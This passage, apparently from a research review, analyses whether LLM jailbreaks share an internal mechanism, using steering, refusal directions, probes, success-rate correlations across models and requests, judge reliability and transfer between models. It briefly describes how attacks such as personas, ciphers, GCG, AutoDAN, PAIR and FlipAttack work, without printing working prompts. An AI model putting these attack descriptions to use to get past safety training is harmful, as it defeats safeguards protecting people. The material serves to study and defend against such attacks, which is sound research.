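Steering can stop a jailbreak without reversing the change the jailbreak made inside the model. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of several signals exceeds a threshold. A persona jailbreak lowers one signal by three units, which brings the sum below the threshold. Subtracting another attack's vector raises a second signal by four units, so the model refuses again, even though the two attacks lower different signals.

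Joad and colleagues found that adding any of their 11 refusal directions to Gemma-2-9B made it refuse nearly everything, even when the direction was computed from requests that merely lacked information. They compare steering to a single control knob. The directions had similar effects partly because the researchers looked for a steering strength that produced at least 90% refusals of harmful prompts. But with weaker steering, the directions still gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a stricter standard, under which adding a direction must cause refusals and ablating it must prevent them. It finds that a single direction is enough to control safety refusals, but that several distinct directions do so about equally well. Finding a direction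 that works therefore doesn't identify the one that an attack changed.

This weakens the cross-cancellation result of Ball and colleagues. Their random vector controls for general disturbance, but a random vector rarely pushes a model toward refusal. A stronger control would be a direction that causes refusals for an unrelated reason, scaled to match the jailbreak vectors' effect on plain requests. If it stopped jailbreaks as well as the jailbreak vectors do, cancellation would not be evidence that the jailbreaks share a cause.

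Some attacks may also have failed because steering damaged the model. In one published example, the steered Vicuna 13B says over and over that various activities are illegal. When the researchers steered Qwen at its last layer, 25% to 43% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 77% under a random vector, but the model often just repeated one token. Even at the middle layer, where the answers were mostly coherent, steering lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 16 percentage points. A drop on a multiple-choice test could mean that the model became confused or that it started refusing ordinary questions, so it can't replace a test on harmless requests.

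### Removing harmfulness from the jailbreak vectors

Ball and colleagues tried to identify the shared part by removing a candidate. From each jailbreak vector $v$ they subtracted whatever lay along the harmfulness direction $u$:

$$v_{\text{res}} = v - \frac{v \cdot u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\, u$$

They then repeated the steering experiment with these residual vectors. If jailbreaks work by suppressing the harmfulness signal, the residual vectors should be worse at stopping other attacks. The table gives the average share of attacks that still succeeded.

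| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Residual vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 19% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14% | 35% | 57% |

The Llama 3 8B figure is the average of the paper's results for its two vectors, 0% and 37.5%. The paper's summary gives 35%, apparently repeating the Llama 3.2 3B value.

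On both Vicuna models and Llama 2, the jailbreak vectors lost about 70% of their advantage over a random vector. They lost about half of it on Qwen and Llama 3.2, and only 3% on MPT 7B. These are averages, and the results varied widely between attacks. On Vicuna 13B, only 10% of attacks succeeded with the residual vector from the jailbreak that bans punctuation and long words. With the one from the jailbreak that uses fake examples in a data format, 71% succeeded, so it did slightly worse than a random vector. So some vectors depend heavily on harmfulness, while others contain something else that works nearly as well.

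Removing the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors barely changed how similar the vectors were to one another, but it removed most of their effect on three models. This is good evidence that the vectors' similarity mostly reflects something other than what makes them work.

This test has the same weakness as the original steering experiment, so it does not establish that suppressing harmfulness is the main shared mechanism on the Vicuna models. Ball and colleagues had validated their harmfulness direction by showing that adding it made models refuse harmless questions. Subtracting a vector that points away from harmfulness adds harmfulness, which pushes the model toward refusal regardless of how the attack works. Subtracting the residual vector does not add that push, so it would work less well even against an attack that left the harmfulness signal unchanged.

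The MPT result could mean that jailbreaks work differently on that model, or that the researchers found a poor harmfulness direction for it. The only example printed for MPT gives the second explanation some support. When the researchers added the direction to a harmless question about peaceful activism, MPT began cautiously but then answered normally, whereas the other three easier models refused in their examples. Ball and colleagues also warn that a single direction may miss part of how a model represents harm.

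### Whether less harmfulness means more success

Their measurements of the harmfulness signal avoid the problem with steering because they change nothing in the model. For plain harmful requests on Vicuna 13B, the similarity between the activations and the harmfulness direction rises quickly over the last words of the instruction, then tends to fall during the answer. Under every jailbreak they plotted, the similarity at the end of the instruction was lower than for the plain requests.

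However, the size of this reduction did not match how often a jailbreak worked. Of the two jailbreaks with the largest reductions, one worked 79% of the time on Vicuna 13B and the other only 33%, compared with 97% for an amoral-advisor persona. The choice of token may partly explain this. Both prompts surround the harmful request with innocent writing tasks, so the last token of the instruction, where the reduction was measured, belongs to one of those tasks. When the researchers instead derived the harmfulness direction by averaging over all the tokens, the reductions were smaller on every model except MPT.

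Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) designed their study, *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, around this problem. They inserted a short learned sequence at a fixed place in the system prompt and measured the final token's attention to it. A classifier trained on harmful and safe prompts turned those measurements into a harmfulness score. They then applied five families of jailbreak templates to 100 harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, and 27 succeeded.

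Successful attacks tended to have lower harmfulness scores than failed ones. A successful attack outscored a failed one in only 22% of pairs (AUC 0.220). The pattern persisted among prompts from the same template family (AUC 0.333), and successes had the lower average score in all five families, although three families had only two successes each. This is what harmfulness suppression predicts, and this comparison is fairer than comparing the average success of different attacks, which vary in many other ways.

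But the drop caused by the template barely predicted which refused requests would become successes (AUC 0.421, where 0.5 is chance). The final harmfulness level was much more predictive (0.254). Plain harmful requests also showed this pattern before any attack (0.128). A model may therefore answer whenever the harmfulness reading is low enough, either because a template lowered it or because the request looked fairly mild from the start. That would explain why Ball and colleagues found lower harmfulness under jailbreaks but no link between the size of the reduction and success.

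### Restoring a signal

Restoration is a more specific test than steering because it tests mediation, meaning whether the attack's effect passes through the restored signal. Yu and colleagues stopped four different attacks by resetting one refusal direction. Their result is therefore better evidence of a shared step than cross-cancellation is.

The experiment by Yu and colleagues isn't a pure test of mediation, because they reset every prompt to the same value, the average over the original harmful requests. A request that started below that average ended up with a stronger refusal signal than it had before the attack, so the correction strengthened the signal as well as restoring it. They describe the procedure as fixing the model's caution "at a relatively high level". Resetting each prompt to its own value from before the attack would remove this problem, and applying the same correction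 to harmless requests in the same templates would show how much caution it adds.

Evidence of mediation also reveals little about where an attack begins. Forcing the model's first word to be an apology would stop many jailbreaks, even if they exploited different weaknesses.

Kumar and Ahuja's LOCA method comes closer to an ideal restoration because it takes its replacement values from the same request without the jailbreak. It also works on newer models: it restored refusal on Gemma 3 27B with about nine changes on average, from layer 36 onward, and on Qwen3-8B with about ten at layer 22.

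LOCA pairs each token of the jailbreak with a token of the plain request, which supplies the replacement value. Random pairing worked about as well as pairing by position or by similarity, so the method probably restores a general sign that the request is harmful instead of undoing what the attack did to a particular word. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that most words of a plain harmful request carry the same safety information. If so, this would favor a shared signal, even though their method looks for a separate explanation of each jailbreak.

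Individual explanations can also be hard to interpret. For one AutoDAN prompt on Llama, two changes in layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a feature that is active after harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature linked to writing code. In layer 3, the same prompt needed five changes, and the researchers could not explain why the last one strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. LOCA also counts an answer as a refusal as soon as its first word matches the first word of the original refusal. In 10% of the Llama cases the researchers examined, the jailbroken answer already began with that word.

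Failed restorations are even harder to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) zeroed the three features that had grown most under each of four successful attacks. None of the interventions restored refusal, and the paper concludes that attacks spread their effects over many features that can substitute for one another. That may be true, but a feature can grow a lot without affecting whether the model refuses. LOCA chooses features by their estimated effect and restores their earlier values instead of zeroing them.

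### Predicting success on unfamiliar attacks

A probe doesn't change the model, so it can't override an attack. But it may learn surface features of a prompt rather than its meaning. *False Sense of Security* (2025) showed this for probes that detect harmful requests. In one set of results, accuracy was at least 99% on four collections of harmful requests but fell to between 18% and 37% on cleaned versions that kept the requests' structure but not their harmful meaning. The probes had mostly learned trigger words and typical phrasings of instructions.

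The probes of Kirch and colleagues may likewise have learned to recognize templates, which would not help with a new template. Accuracy below 50% could also result from a badly placed threshold. Suppose a held-out attack works 35% of the time and a probe's threshold is so low that it predicts success for every prompt. Its accuracy is 35%, even if it scores every successful prompt higher than every failed one.

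Luo and colleagues measured how well a classifier could rank successful jailbreaks above failed ones on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Kirch and colleagues had tested. They trained the classifier to predict success instead of harmfulness and held out one template family at a time. It reached an AUC of 0.875, so signs of success did carry over to the held-out templates. When trained on all the families, it also clearly beat a baseline that used only each family's success rate. On WildJailbreak, a more varied collection of jailbreaks, its AUC was 0.725, against 0.651 for a model that used only the words of the prompt.

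This result narrows Kirch and colleagues' claim but does not refute it. Luo and colleagues used only five jailbreak families, all templates, with 27 successes in total. They say their test does not cover transfer between fundamentally different kinds of attack. Suffixes and ciphers could still succeed for reasons that a classifier trained on templates would miss.

Kirch and colleagues can argue that their probes detect more than surface features, because using a probe to guide changes to the model's activations also changed how often the model gave harmful answers. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) has no such evidence for its own probes, so it calls them "directional evidence, not a causal test".

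The reply is only partly convincing, because the same activations can both identify a template and cause a jailbreak. A jailbreak vector is just the average trace that a template leaves in the activations, and adding one to a plain request often makes the model comply. A probe that had learned only those traces could therefore guide an effective intervention. A better experiment would train a probe on nine of the ten attacks and use it to try to stop the tenth. If the probe predicted the tenth attack badly but the intervention still stopped it, the attacks would share a cause that the probe's predictions had missed.

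### How much depends on the models

Some of the disagreement may come from the models tested rather than the methods. Ball and colleagues have results for a dozen or more attacks only on models that are easy to jailbreak. Kirch and colleagues found that their probes transferred best on Ministral-8B, the easiest to jailbreak of their five models. The two studies therefore roughly agree on such models. On models that refuse more reliably, Kirch and colleagues found poor transfer, while Ball and colleagues could test only two or three attacks. Stronger safety training might remove the weaknesses that attacks share, so that each remaining attack exploits a different one, but having fewer successful prompts to learn from would produce the same pattern.

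The models in the steering and probing studies are also small and mostly old. Vicuna and MPT date from 2023, and nearly all the models have 14 billion parameters or fewer. Gemma 3 27B is a rare exception, but it was tested with a single method on 140 jailbreaks. These tests require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for the leading commercial models, so they have to compare attacks on those models by success rate.

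## Whether success with one style predicts success with another

If two attacks exploit the same weakness, success with one should predict success with the other. This prediction covers two different correlations, one across models and one across requests to a single model. If role-play and ciphers share a weakness, models that often fall to role-play should also often fall to ciphers. On a single model, both should get answers to the same harmful requests.

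Success rates for two jailbreak styles may correlate across models only because some models had more safety training than others. Comparing requests on a single model avoids this problem, but the success rates may still correlate because some requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the attack.

### An example with 100 requests

Suppose that two attacks each break 40 of 100 requests, meaning that the model gives the harmful answer. If the attacks succeed independently, the second should break 40% of the requests that the first broke, so they overlap on 16 and together break 40 + 40 − 16 = 64. If they succeed on exactly the same requests, they overlap on 40 and together still break only 40. The usual measure of this overlap is the phi correlation:

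$$\phi = \frac{p_{AB} - p_A\,p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of requests on which attacks A and B succeed, and $p_{AB}$ is the share on which both succeed. Phi is 0 for the independent attacks and 1 for the identical ones.

Now suppose that half the requests are easy and half are hard, and that each attack has a 70% chance of breaking an easy request and a 10% chance of breaking a hard one. Each attack still breaks 40 requests on average (35 easy and 5 hard). If the attacks succeed independently within each half, the number of requests that both break averages 0.7 × 0.7 × 50 = 24.5 easy ones and 0.1 × 0.1 × 50 = 0.5 hard ones.

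| Two attacks that each break 40 of 100 requests | Broken by both | Broken by at least one | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, all requests equally hard | 16 | 64 | 0 |
| Independent, half the requests easy and half hard | 25 | 55 | 0.375 |
| Identical | 40 | 40 | 1 |

The correlation of 0.375 comes entirely from the requests, with no shared mechanism between the attacks.

The correlation between two attacks should therefore be compared with the correlation between two runs of the same attack, not with zero. In the second row, the correlation between runs would also be 0.375 if luck decided each outcome once the difficulty was fixed. If the correlation between different attacks is much lower than the correlation between runs, some requests are probably vulnerable to one attack in particular. There is no sign of this if the two correlations are equal, although the attacks could still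 work in different ways.

### Models that resist one attack and fall to another

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) measured how often six attacks succeeded on five undefended models before testing a defense. They used 200 harmful requests for most attacks and judged the answers with HarmBench's classifier. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR searched for prompts against each model directly. The other three were fixed handwritten templates, persuasive rewrites, and FlipAttack, which scrambles the request and has the model restore it.

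| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Handwritten templates | Persuasion | FlipAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 58% | 3% | 11% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Llama3-8B | 17.5% | 0% | 18.5% | 3% | 3% | 23% |
| Gemma2-2B | 59.5% | 89.5% | 31% | 39% | 5% | 21% |
| Gemma2-9B | 40% | 81% | 32% | 47% | 3% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46% | 19% | 27% | 11% | 7.5% | 61% |

Llama2-7B and Gemma2-2B are almost equally vulnerable to GCG, but AutoDAN worked 3% of the time on one and 89.5% on the other. Results for some other pairs of attacks match much better. The five models rank in the same order of vulnerability to PAIR and to the handwritten templates, which gives a Spearman rank correlation of 1. The correlation is 0 between GCG and PAIR, and −0.6 between GCG and FlipAttack.

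Five models are too few to take these coefficients literally. Two unrelated attacks would rank five models in the same order once in 120 times, and six attacks form 15 pairs, any of which could match by chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that even models trained with the same recipe can be vulnerable to different attacks. Still, the pattern is plausible, since PAIR and the templates both put the request inside readable text that makes answering seem acceptable, while GCG adds gibberish.

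Coalson and Hong also report that all six attacks weakened the refusal direction in most cases, by up to 83%. The attacks may therefore share an internal step even though their success rates differ so much.

The success rates in Ball and colleagues' study show a similar split. Of the four models that were easier to jailbreak, MPT 7B was the least vulnerable to GCG (13% success) and the most vulnerable to fake examples in a data format (99%). On Vicuna 7B, GCG worked 86% of the time and the fake examples worked 97% of the time.

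Including a model with weak safety training can make unrelated attacks look correlated. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models with the same judge, and every attack worked at least 50% of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early chat model. On the newer GPT-5.1, the average success rate was 29.5%, but six attacks never worked and one worked 94% of the time.

Success rates for two attacks could be negatively correlated across models of differing ability if one attack depends on a skill that the other doesn't need. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that small models with higher MMLU scores were better at refusing plain harmful requests but were more vulnerable to a more sophisticated attack that disguises its intent. The paper's explanation is that these models follow instructions better.

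Recent commercial models also differ from one another more under some attacks than under others. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. In one attack, TAP, an attacker model uses the target's answers to develop a tree of prompts and prune the weak branches. The other, PAP, rewrites the request persuasively once, without feedback. The table gives success rates among attempts that drew any response.

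| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One-shot persuasion (PAP) | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The models rank in the same order of vulnerability to persuasion and to tree search, so the rank correlation is 1. But Fable 5.1 was more than ten times as vulnerable to persuasion as Fable 5 and only slightly more vulnerable to tree search, a difference that a rank correlation doesn't show. The Fable 5.1 tests used a newer attacker model, which may have written more persuasive prompts and so caused part of this difference. Fixed disguises such as encodings and stock role-play worked on at most 0.2% of attempts against the two models they were tested on.

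### Which categories of attack work best

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), published by the industry consortium MLCommons, reports averages for whole categories of attack. The benchmark tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first unchanged and then under 11 attacks. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.1% of the unchanged requests and 18.7% of the attacked ones.

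| Category | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas (structured formats around the request) | 32.8% |
| Encoding, direct override and two kinds of perturbation | 12.0–14.9% |

The benchmark's researchers suggest that giving the model a legitimate-looking frame or a structured format to fill in works better than altering the surface of the request. This fits two or more weaknesses, but averages over all the models can't show whether both of the stronger categories worked on the same models or the same requests. Encodings may also have failed because some models could not decode them, which is unrelated to safety.

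Three of the large models gave unsafe answers less often under attack than to the plain requests, possibly because they refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever the request inside it. Well-known attacks of every style would then fail together because the models recognize their wording. That correlation would reflect a shared defense against familiar prompts, but it wouldn't show what the attacks have in common when they succeed.

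### The same requests or different ones

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the baseline needed for the worked example. They mainly wanted to know whether different safeguards around a model fail on the same requests. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, one at a time, including a guard model that classifies prompts and answers, two probes that read Vicuna's activations, and a filter for improbable text. For each safeguard and each of 100 harmful requests, they ran an AutoDAN-style genetic search three times to look for a prompt that would get through.

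Excluding the guard model, the phi correlations between safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations alone don't show that safeguards share weaknesses, because the correlation between two runs of the attack with no safeguard averaged 0.62, with three comparisons ranging from 0.56 to 0.66. Five of the 15 pairs of safeguards exceeded this average, by at most 0.026. The study therefore gives no evidence that any two safeguards share a weakness beyond the attack's tendency to succeed on the same requests each time.

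Most of the correlation between safeguards came from request difficulty. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request broke the unprotected model, the average phi between safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. The drop was 34% on Llama-2-7B, but the attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests, and agreement between pairs of unprotected runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. Correlations between rare events are too unstable for this comparison, and any study of models that resist most attacks will have the same problem.

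The search wrote new prompts for each safeguard, so these figures describe requests rather than individual prompts. A request can succeed against two safeguards even if the prompt that beat each one would fail against the other. Similarly, if role-play and a gibberish suffix both get an answer to the same request, that may be due more to the request than to any similarity between the attacks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared two attack families directly. The second is a rewriting attack much like PAIR. Across the safeguards other than the guard model, phi between the two families was only 0.11 to 0.21. On the unprotected model, 300 attempts with each attack had these results:

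| | Rewriting attack succeeded | Rewriting attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack succeeded | 61 | 161 |
| Genetic attack failed | 6 | 72 |

These counts give a phi of about 0.21, which is only weak evidence for distinct weaknesses. The genetic attack succeeded 74% of the time and the rewriting attack 22%, and with rates that far apart phi cannot exceed about 0.32. Both attacks succeeded on 61 attempts, which is closer to the maximum possible overlap of 67 than to the roughly 50 expected if the attacks were independent. Two runs of the rewriting attack agreed with each other at only 0.30, so 0.21 with a different attack is not especially low. The rewriting attack mostly succeeded where the genetic attack also did. A difference in effort could explain that, since the genetic attack tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request and the rewriting attack 24.

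The guard model is the exception, because the genetic attack got past it 3% of the time and the rewriting attack 19%. 55 attempts succeeded only with the rewriting attack, and 6 only with the genetic attack. The number of tries can't explain this, because the rewriting attack made far fewer. The genetic search builds prompts from stock framing sentences, which the guard model flags as a jailbreak, while the rewriting attack makes the request itself look harmless. This is good evidence that the two attacks work differently, but it exposes a weakness in the guard model rather than in Vicuna's own safety training.

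### How much several variants break together

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, May 2026) studies overlap using union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds. It tests three versions of PAIR on 100 requests from HarmBench. The attacker model relied on role-play in one version, logical appeals in another and claims of authority in the third, and could revise its prompt for one to three rounds. The last column below gives the coverage that three independent attacks with the same success rates would have reached.

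| Model and rounds | Best single version | Any of the three | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 1 | 24% | 48% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B, 2 | 47% | 75% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B, 3 | 69% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 1 | 35% | 66% | 68% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2 | 61% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 3 | 75% | 93% | 96% |

The paper calls the versions complementary because together they succeed on many more requests than the best one does alone. This gives developers a good reason to test all three, but it doesn't show that each version exploits a different weakness. The combined coverage is close to what independent attacks would reach, and chance would produce much the same result if it largely decided whether a run succeeded. The paper lacks a control that runs one version three times. If that also raised coverage from 69% to nearly 88%, the choice of persuasion strategy would hardly matter.

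The paper's other test used 36 variants of bijection learning, which teaches the model an invented cipher through examples and then sends the request in it. On Mistral-7B, the best variant succeeded on 81% of requests, and at least one variant succeeded on every request. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best variant succeeded on 17%, the average variant on 2.7%, and at least one variant on 43%. If the variants' successes had been independent, that average would have produced a combined rate of at least 62%. The variants therefore tended to succeed on the same requests on Llama, as would be expected if some requests are easier to jailbreak in general or easier to send in cipher.

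Variants of one attack can overlap in their successes as little as unrelated attacks would. Low overlap between role-play and cipher attacks is therefore weak evidence that they exploit separate weaknesses, unless it is clearly lower than the overlap within each family.

One reason for low overlap is that a model's answers to the same prompt vary. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) collected ten answers to each jailbreak prompt and found that for nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. Using only one answer per prompt therefore adds noise that weakens every correlation.

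Counting how many tries each request takes is more reliable. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) did this with an attack that sends randomly altered versions of a request until one works. Across runs on GPT-4o mini with different random seeds, the rankings of requests by difficulty correlated at 0.78 and 0.86. This supports the view that a request's difficulty is fairly stable, at least for this attack on this model.

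### Expert and random combinations

The correlation was much higher in a comparison of jailbreaks chosen by an expert with jailbreaks assembled at random. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a July report from the research organization FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as fictional frames, personas, encodings and follow-up messages. They drew 1,000 random combinations, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks models to test them) put together another 500. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

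The expert's combinations worked more often than those from random search. They yielded 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 63 from random search, and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 18. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. Across the ten pairs of model and domain (two models, five domains), the average success rates of the expert and random sets had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise improves attacks on the same weak points instead of finding new ones.

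The result is weak evidence on whether different styles share a weakness. Both sets of attacks used the same building blocks and were spread about evenly over the same 23 core strategies, so each set mixed nearly every style. The correlation shows that the two mixtures tended to do well in the same domains, which again reflects request difficulty, here measured for groups of requests. With only two models, part of the correlation could also come from one model being weaker in every domain.

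The automated judges may also have raised the correlation. In a check against human labels, they missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology but 11% in cyber. Such misses lower the biology score for both sets of attacks, which makes the two sets look more alike.

The results for individual building blocks are more relevant to attack styles. Some raised success rates on both models and in most domains, while others helped only in some combinations of model and domain. This favors a few partly overlapping weaknesses over a single one. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks in either set, so this comparison could not show whether the attacks share a weakness on the most resistant models.

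### How judges change the correlation

Random mistakes in judging whether attacks succeeded weaken the correlation between styles, but mistakes that recur on the same requests or models can create one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges on eight attacks, three small models and 50 requests. Translating requests into languages with little training text succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when judged by a language model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers reviewed 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

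Changing the judge can reverse the sign of the correlation between two attacks' success rates. The table uses Nguyen and colleagues' success rates for PAIR and GCG, listed in the order Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen3.

| Judge | PAIR | GCG | Rank correlation across the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 88%, 96%, 90% | 34%, 90%, 74% | 1 |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 60%, 44%, 34% | 4%, 36%, 24% | −0.5 |
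| Language model scoring the answer's content | 8%, 34%, 20% | 18%, 34%, 28% | 1 |

Three models are far too few to estimate a correlation, but the reversal shows how much a conclusion can depend on the judge. Even strong models often disagree as judges. In Franco's study, five recent models from different companies judged the same 6,840 attempts, and the share they labeled harmful ranged from 20% to 66.5%.

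The correlation can also change when a judge gives no verdict. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main judge gave none for 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly ones from the genetic attack that a second judge then labeled harmful. Counting all 240 as failed attacks would have raised agreement between two unprotected runs from 0.62 to 0.685. This is probably because the judge tended to give no verdict on the same requests in every run, so the runs would have appeared to fail together.

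In a check against human labels, MLCommons' judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Its false-alarm rate must be lower on the benchmark as a whole, probably because the benchmark includes more plain refusals. At 37.9%, the judge would have flagged at least that share of answers in every category, but even role-play scored only 35.7%. The judge's error rate therefore depends on the kind of answer, which differs between attack styles, so some of the gap between categories may come from the judge.

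Reading a model's answers can catch errors that an automated judge misses. In Ball and colleagues' study, automated judges gave an attack that splits up the request a success rate of 86% on Qwen, but a manual check found that the model often just repeated the question. The researchers dropped the attack from their main analysis of Qwen.

### Attack budgets and lost answer quality

More attempts raise the success rate even if each attempt is no better. If an attempt works with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

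$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

An attack that works 1% of the time on a given request has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues show how extra attempts can change which attack comes out ahead. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat the nested-fiction attack DeepInception by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 answers per request and DeepInception got one. When they allowed each attack at most five answers and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, it trailed DeepInception by 50 points.

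The number of tries allowed per request also changes the correlation between attacks. Suppose each attack in the worked example gets 20 independent tries per request instead of one. Each attack now almost always succeeds on the easy requests, and it succeeds 88% of the time on the hard ones. Phi drops from 0.375 to about 0.06, although the model, the requests and the attacks are the same as before. Two studies of the same pair of attacks could therefore report quite different correlations just because one allowed more tries.

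Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse, and a strict judge may then record a failure for reasons unrelated to safety. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* by giving Claude models multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology, under 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. Role-play and injected instructions caused little loss in every model except Haiku, but complex ciphers still caused large losses in the weaker models, which often failed to decode them.

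If a judge counts only useful answers as successes, ciphers will seem to fail on weak models, where role-play may work well. The two attacks would then look unrelated or even opposed across models, although the cipher failed because the model couldn't read it. Within one model, attacks can instead look more alike than they are. Under jailbreaks, Zhu and colleagues' models lost 21.8% of their accuracy on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on a test that mostly needed recall, so a request that takes difficult reasoning may fail under every elaborate attack. Researchers could check for both problems by putting harmless questions of similar difficulty through the same jailbreaks and comparing the attacks only on requests that the model can still answer well in disguise.

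## Whether the same jailbreaks break different models

Testing the same jailbreak prompts on different models helps show whether a jailbreak exploits something about how any model represents language or an accident of one model's training. In the first case it should also work on models from other developers, and in the second it should usually fail on them.

Transfer between models is weaker evidence of whether different attacks share a mechanism. Role-play and ciphers could both transfer because every model has the same two unrelated weaknesses. Attacks that all work by lowering the same refusal signal could still fail to transfer, since the prompts that lower it might vary by chance from model to model. But if one family of attacks transfers much better than another, the two probably don't depend on exactly the same thing.

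### Attack strength and similar representations

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied what makes a jailbreak transfer between models. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts from 20 open models. The models were from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families and had 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

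A judge scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful). A prompt's strength on a model was its average score over the ten answers, and the prompt counted as a success if any answer scored at least 0.5. For each pair of models, the researchers used AUC to measure how well strength on one model predicted success on the other, then averaged the AUCs for the two directions.

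They also measured how similarly two models represent harmless text. Activations can't be compared directly, because models differ in size and in what each dimension stands for. Instead, the researchers gave each model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and found, for each instruction, the 100 others with the closest activations. Linking every instruction to its neighbors gives a graph $G$ for each model. The similarity of models $A$ and $B$ is the share of links that appear in both graphs, out of all the links in either:

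$$m(A, B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

No pair of very similar models had weak transfer. Transfer varied among less similar pairs and was sometimes strong, so similar representations seem to be enough for transfer but not necessary. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Only six of the 20 models are that large, which leaves 15 pairs, three of which compare versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama.

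Models from the same family also had more similar representations, as Angell (2026) pointed out in a talk about the study. They often share training data, and probably safety training too, which could explain why jailbreaks transfer between them even if representations play no role. A listener suggested a counterexample in which a Llama model would represent harmless text almost identically before and after refusal training, but respond very differently to harmful requests. Angell accepted that such cases could exist, but argued that harmless prompts are the harder test, so a correlation found with them means more.

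### Making one model more like another

To test whether similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer, Angell and colleagues made one model more similar to another. They used distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers. The teacher was the model they wanted to attack, and they trained the student on its answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained the student on its own refusals of harmful requests, because fine-tuning on harmless data alone tends to erase safety training. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

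The researchers trained student models to imitate teacher models from different families, using three pairs. When Qwen2.5-14B imitated Gemma-2-27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and the other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, both for the fixed set of prompts and for GCG suffixes that the researchers optimized against the student. Angell described the improvement for the suffixes as marginal on the smallest pair and roughly 50% or more on the larger ones.

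This is better evidence than the correlation, but the transfer score covers only jailbreaks that are strong on the student. If distillation made the student harder to jailbreak, the score would exclude weaker attacks, and the remaining ones might transfer better to any model.

At least one attack, an amoral-advisor persona, became much weaker after Qwen2.5-7B was trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, which resists that persona. The attack had originally scored almost 0.9 on Qwen. Qwen may have picked up Llama's resistance along with its way of representing text, or the extra training may have made it more cautious in general. When a listener raised these possibilities, Angell said the evidence might not be enough to tell them apart. Distilling from an unrelated teacher and then measuring transfer to the original target would help distinguish them.

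### Personas and ciphers

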